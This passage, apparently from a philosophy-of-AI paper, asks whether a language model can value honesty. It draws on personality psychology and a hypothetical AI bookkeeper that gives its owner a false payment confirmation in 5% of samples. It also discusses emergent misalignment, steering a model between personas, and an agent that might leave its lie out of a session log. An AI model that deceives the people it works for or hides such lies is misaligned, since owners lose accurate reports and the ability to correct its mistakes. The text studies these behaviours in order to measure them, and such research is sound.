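Psychologists have long known that a person's behaviour varies greatly from moment to moment. *How Stable, Really?* recounts work by William Fleeson and Gallagher, who repeatedly asked people to rate their own behaviour over the previous half hour. Behaviour varied more within one person than between people, and the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". Yet people's scores on an ordinary personality questionnaire predicted their average behaviour.

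According to *Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion*, Fleeson concluded that a person should be described by the whole distribution of their momentary states, not only the average. On this view, an extravert is someone whose distribution is centred further towards outgoing behaviour, even though they are sometimes quiet.

The averages can be very stable even when single moments are not. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the variance in momentary behaviour lies between people. If the moments are otherwise independent, two separate averages of $n$ moments will correlate across people at

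$$r_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 between single moments for the five main personality traits. If that correlation is 0.25, averages of ten moments correlate at 0.77 and averages of 50 at 0.94. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found similar stability in practice. Participants' average experiences in one week correlated with those in the next at 0.96 for neuroticism, 0.95 for extraversion and 0.93 for openness. The size of their fluctuations was less stable, with correlations of 0.69, 0.82 and 0.67 for the same traits. More than half of the variance in these experiences was between people, so how variable people seem depends on who takes part and what researchers measure.

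It is harder to show that people's values vary as much. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong et al., 2026) scored three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users on 26 dimensions, including ten kinds of value such as benevolence and security. It attributes about 74% of the variance to differences between posts by the same person, but that share includes measurement error, which may be large. The paper scored every post by two methods, and their scores for the same dimension had an average correlation of only 0.06. The methods agreed much better about the overall pattern of a post's scores across dimensions, so the scores aren't pure noise, but the 74% isn't a good estimate of how much people's values change.

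Fleeson's work supports one part of the comparison with language models, because it shows that a tendency can be real and predictive without appearing on every occasion. It doesn't show that a split between samples is harmless. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write a person's behaviour as

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is a stable level, $s(X)$ is the response to the situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A person who is talkative at dinner and quiet in a meeting is responding to the situation. The corresponding variation in a language model is the variation between prompts. The bookkeeper's 95/5 split occurs with the prompt held constant, so it belongs to $\varepsilon$. No psychologist can put a person back into exactly the same moment a hundred times, so nobody knows how large this term is in people once everything about the situation is fixed.

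Memory is a more important difference. Someone who lies to an employer can remember it the next day, regret it, confess, and take more care in future. These reactions are part of our evidence that the person values honesty, and they make another lie less likely. The bookkeeper's samples share nothing after the fork, so in the 95 honest ones the model has no record of the five lies and can't make up for them or learn from them.

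Within one conversation, the comparison is closer. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. When asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten samples. They then pushed the stored activations from its earlier replies towards the Assistant end of the axis found by Lu and colleagues, without changing the text. In all ten new samples, it called itself a language model. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a model's later replies draw on a record of its earlier character in the stored activations, as well as on the text.

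Beckmann and Butlin also compare a change of persona during a conversation to the case of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. People usually regard him as the same man before and after, and he kept his earlier memories. Similarly, a bookkeeper that starts to lie halfway through a conversation still has everything it wrote while honest in its input, whereas separate samples have no such link to each other.

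Software can link one session to the next by keeping a written record. The characters in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example record what they have observed and use it to plan the next day. If a bookkeeping agent kept such a record, a later session could read about the false confirmation number and tell the owner. Whether it did so would be better evidence about its values than an apology in the original conversation, because the later session would have to act on the information. But a deceptive session might leave the lie out of the record.

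### Four tests of stability

Models with the same 95/5 split can differ in ways that matter for their values. Four measurements would show these differences: how concentrated the answers are across samples, how stable they are when the prompt is reworded, whether the model recovers after a bad start, and whether its choices are consistent with one another.

Concentration, here the 95% rate of honest answers, depends partly on the sampling settings. Suppose a single token determines whether the bookkeeper's answer is honest or deceptive, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the deceptive answer would appear in about 0.3% of samples, and at a temperature of 2 in about 19%. The network would be the same in all three cases. It is therefore more accurate to attribute the tendency to the network together with its sampling settings, a combination that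 Shanahan and colleagues call the simulator.

Steadiness is how little a model's behavior varies when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as whether the owner writes "Did the payments go out correctly?" or "Were there any problems with the payments?" In log-odds, a 95% rate of honesty is about 2.9. If irrelevant rewordings move this by up to 1 in either direction, honesty stays between 87 and 98%. If they move it by up to 3, honesty ranges from 49% to almost 100%, and 95% is the rate for one wording rather than for the model in general. But some changes should matter. If the owner is planning a surprise party for a colleague and wants it kept secret, a model that keeps the secret hasn't stopped valuing honesty.

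Recovery concerns what happens after the model has already written something false. Let $a$ be the share of samples that contain a lie at some point, and $r$ the share of these in which the model corrects it before the conversation ends. If deception means a lie that the model never corrects, then

$$a(1-r) = 0.05$$

One model that fits this equation lies in 5% of samples and never corrects itself. Another starts to lie in 50% of samples and corrects itself nine times out of ten. Both leave the owner deceived 5% of the time. Suppose each model takes over a conversation in which its earlier words already contain a lie, and behaves as it does after its own lies. The first would deceive the owner every time and the second 10% of the time. A single figure for honesty does not show that the first model is less inclined to lie while the second is better at returning to the truth.

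To test whether a model recovers from a lie, testers should use lies the model sampled itself. Macar and colleagues found that reasoning often returned to its earlier course after they inserted a sentence from elsewhere, so a planted lie could make a model look better at recovering than it is. Testers should also count a recovery only when the model explicitly corrects the lie. If they just cut off deceptive samples early and draw new endings, many will turn honest because honesty is the more common outcome.

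Coherence across choices is the most informative of the four for deciding whether there is a second character. Suppose the owner asks ten questions in a session, each question gives the model a chance to hide a mistake, and 5% of all answers are deceptive. If each answer is deceptive independently of the others, about 60% of sessions are wholly honest, nearly all the rest contain one or two lies, and almost none are wholly deceptive. If the first reply determines whether the whole session is honest or deceptive, 95% of sessions are wholly honest and 5% are wholly deceptive.

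Daniel Dennett proposed a standard that helps to choose between descriptions like these. On this standard, a pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every detail. Keeling and Street use it to argue that characters in conversations could have minds. If a model answers ten questions in each of 1,000 sessions, recording which answers are deceptive takes 10,000 bits at one bit per answer. If 5% of the answers are deceptive, an efficient code that uses only this rate needs about 2,860 bits. If the deceptive answers also come in whole sessions, a code that uses this fact needs about 290. The description with two kinds of session is then about ten times shorter, apart from the small number of bits needed to state it, which is a reason to speak of an honest bookkeeper and a deceptive one.

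But a whole session of lies can still come from the same character. Once the model has invented a confirmation number, it may keep lying to protect the first lie, as an ordinary person who panicked would. To tell the difference, testers could copy the session after the first lie and ask about something unrelated, such as whether to warn customers about a faulty heater. If the model is as likely to recommend the warning as it is after an honest reply, the deception is narrow. If it also becomes careless about customers' safety, its values have changed more broadly.

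Research on emergent misalignment shows that broad changes of this kind can happen after fine-tuning. Beckmann and Butlin describe work on a direction in a model's activations that normally responds strongly to tasks the Assistant likes, such as creative writing, and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model adopted an "evil" persona, the same direction responded strongly to phishing. They also cite evidence that ordinary role-play leaves a model's internal representations of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changes them more. Researchers could look for the same difference between the bookkeeper's honest and deceptive sessions.

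Coherence also has to extend beyond one kind of mistake, since on the working definition of a value, a model that values honesty should favour it in many different choices. Suppose a model working as a bookkeeper admits to 95% of its payment errors but praises every business plan it sees, however bad. Its habit of reporting payment errors is useful to the owner but is weak evidence that it values honesty in general.

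Two different bookkeepers could have the same 95/5 split. The first gives similar answers to every reasonable wording of a question, usually corrects a lie within a few sentences, and is just as honest about deadlines, advice and privacy. It is natural to say this model values honesty and sometimes fails to live up to it. The second model lies throughout any session that starts badly, never corrects itself, and also becomes less considerate in other ways. Its honest sessions may be just as good as the first model's, but calling the deceptive ones lapses is misleading, because nothing in those sessions favours honesty.

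### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that either model values anything. An actor who plays an honest clerk on 19 nights and a swindler on the twentieth doesn't have a 95% commitment to honesty, and we can learn nothing about the actor's own values from the performances. Shanahan and colleagues go further and argue that there is no actor with a true voice behind the role-play.

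The sceptic can add that the standards for having a desire are too low. Chalmers avoids claiming that models have ordinary desires and speaks instead of quasi-desires. Congdon quotes his definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), by which a system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the desire. Chalmers concedes that this standard is easy to meet, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as desiring to cross the floor. Congdon objects that an instruction to play a villain instantly reverses what a model seems to believe. He argues that if one prompt can do that, the model is making a prediction that depends heavily on context, and calling that prediction a psychological state adds little.

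The comparison with an actor is weaker than it looks. We discount an actor's roles because there is a person behind them whose values we could learn about in other ways. Keeling and Street make a related point about two people playing a queen and a bard in *Dungeons & Dragons*. We don't need to credit the characters with minds, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that a language model has no such player, there is no simpler set of values to appeal to, and "value" could usefully refer only to the characters' tendencies. If some hidden actor or selection mechanism does explain both the honest and the deceptive sessions, the sceptic is right about the characters, but the model then has a stable goal of a different kind.

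The vacuum cleaner shows why attributing a value has to help us predict something new. If we already know its map and program, adding that it desires a clean floor tells us little. Saying that the bookkeeper values honesty would be useful if its honesty about payments predicted what it would do about missed deadlines or a bad business plan. If the 95% holds only for one wording or one kind of question, the sceptic is right, and we should describe the habit without calling it a value.

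Congdon's villain is less of a problem for a dispositional account, on which behaviour always depends on circumstances. A person who plays a villain because a friend asked them to hasn't become dishonest. But this defence applies only while everyone knows it is a game. If a model doing the bookkeeping slips into the villain's role unasked and misreports the money, it has deceived the owner. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a system can affect the world, it starts to matter less whether the system is acting for itself or playing an agent that acts for itself.

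The sceptic's intuition is still right in one respect, because a model could hold honesty as a value in the working sense and still not be honest enough to keep the accounts. We call people honest when we can rely on them even if lying would be convenient, and how reliable they have to be depends on the stakes. Nobody would call an accountant 95% honest if they covered up one mistake in 20 with a forged confirmation. If 1,000 companies used the bookkeeper and each asked about one misdirected payment, about 50 owners would hear a consistent, confident lie. They could not tell from the conversation that most other owners had heard the truth, so each of them would still need to check the bank statement.
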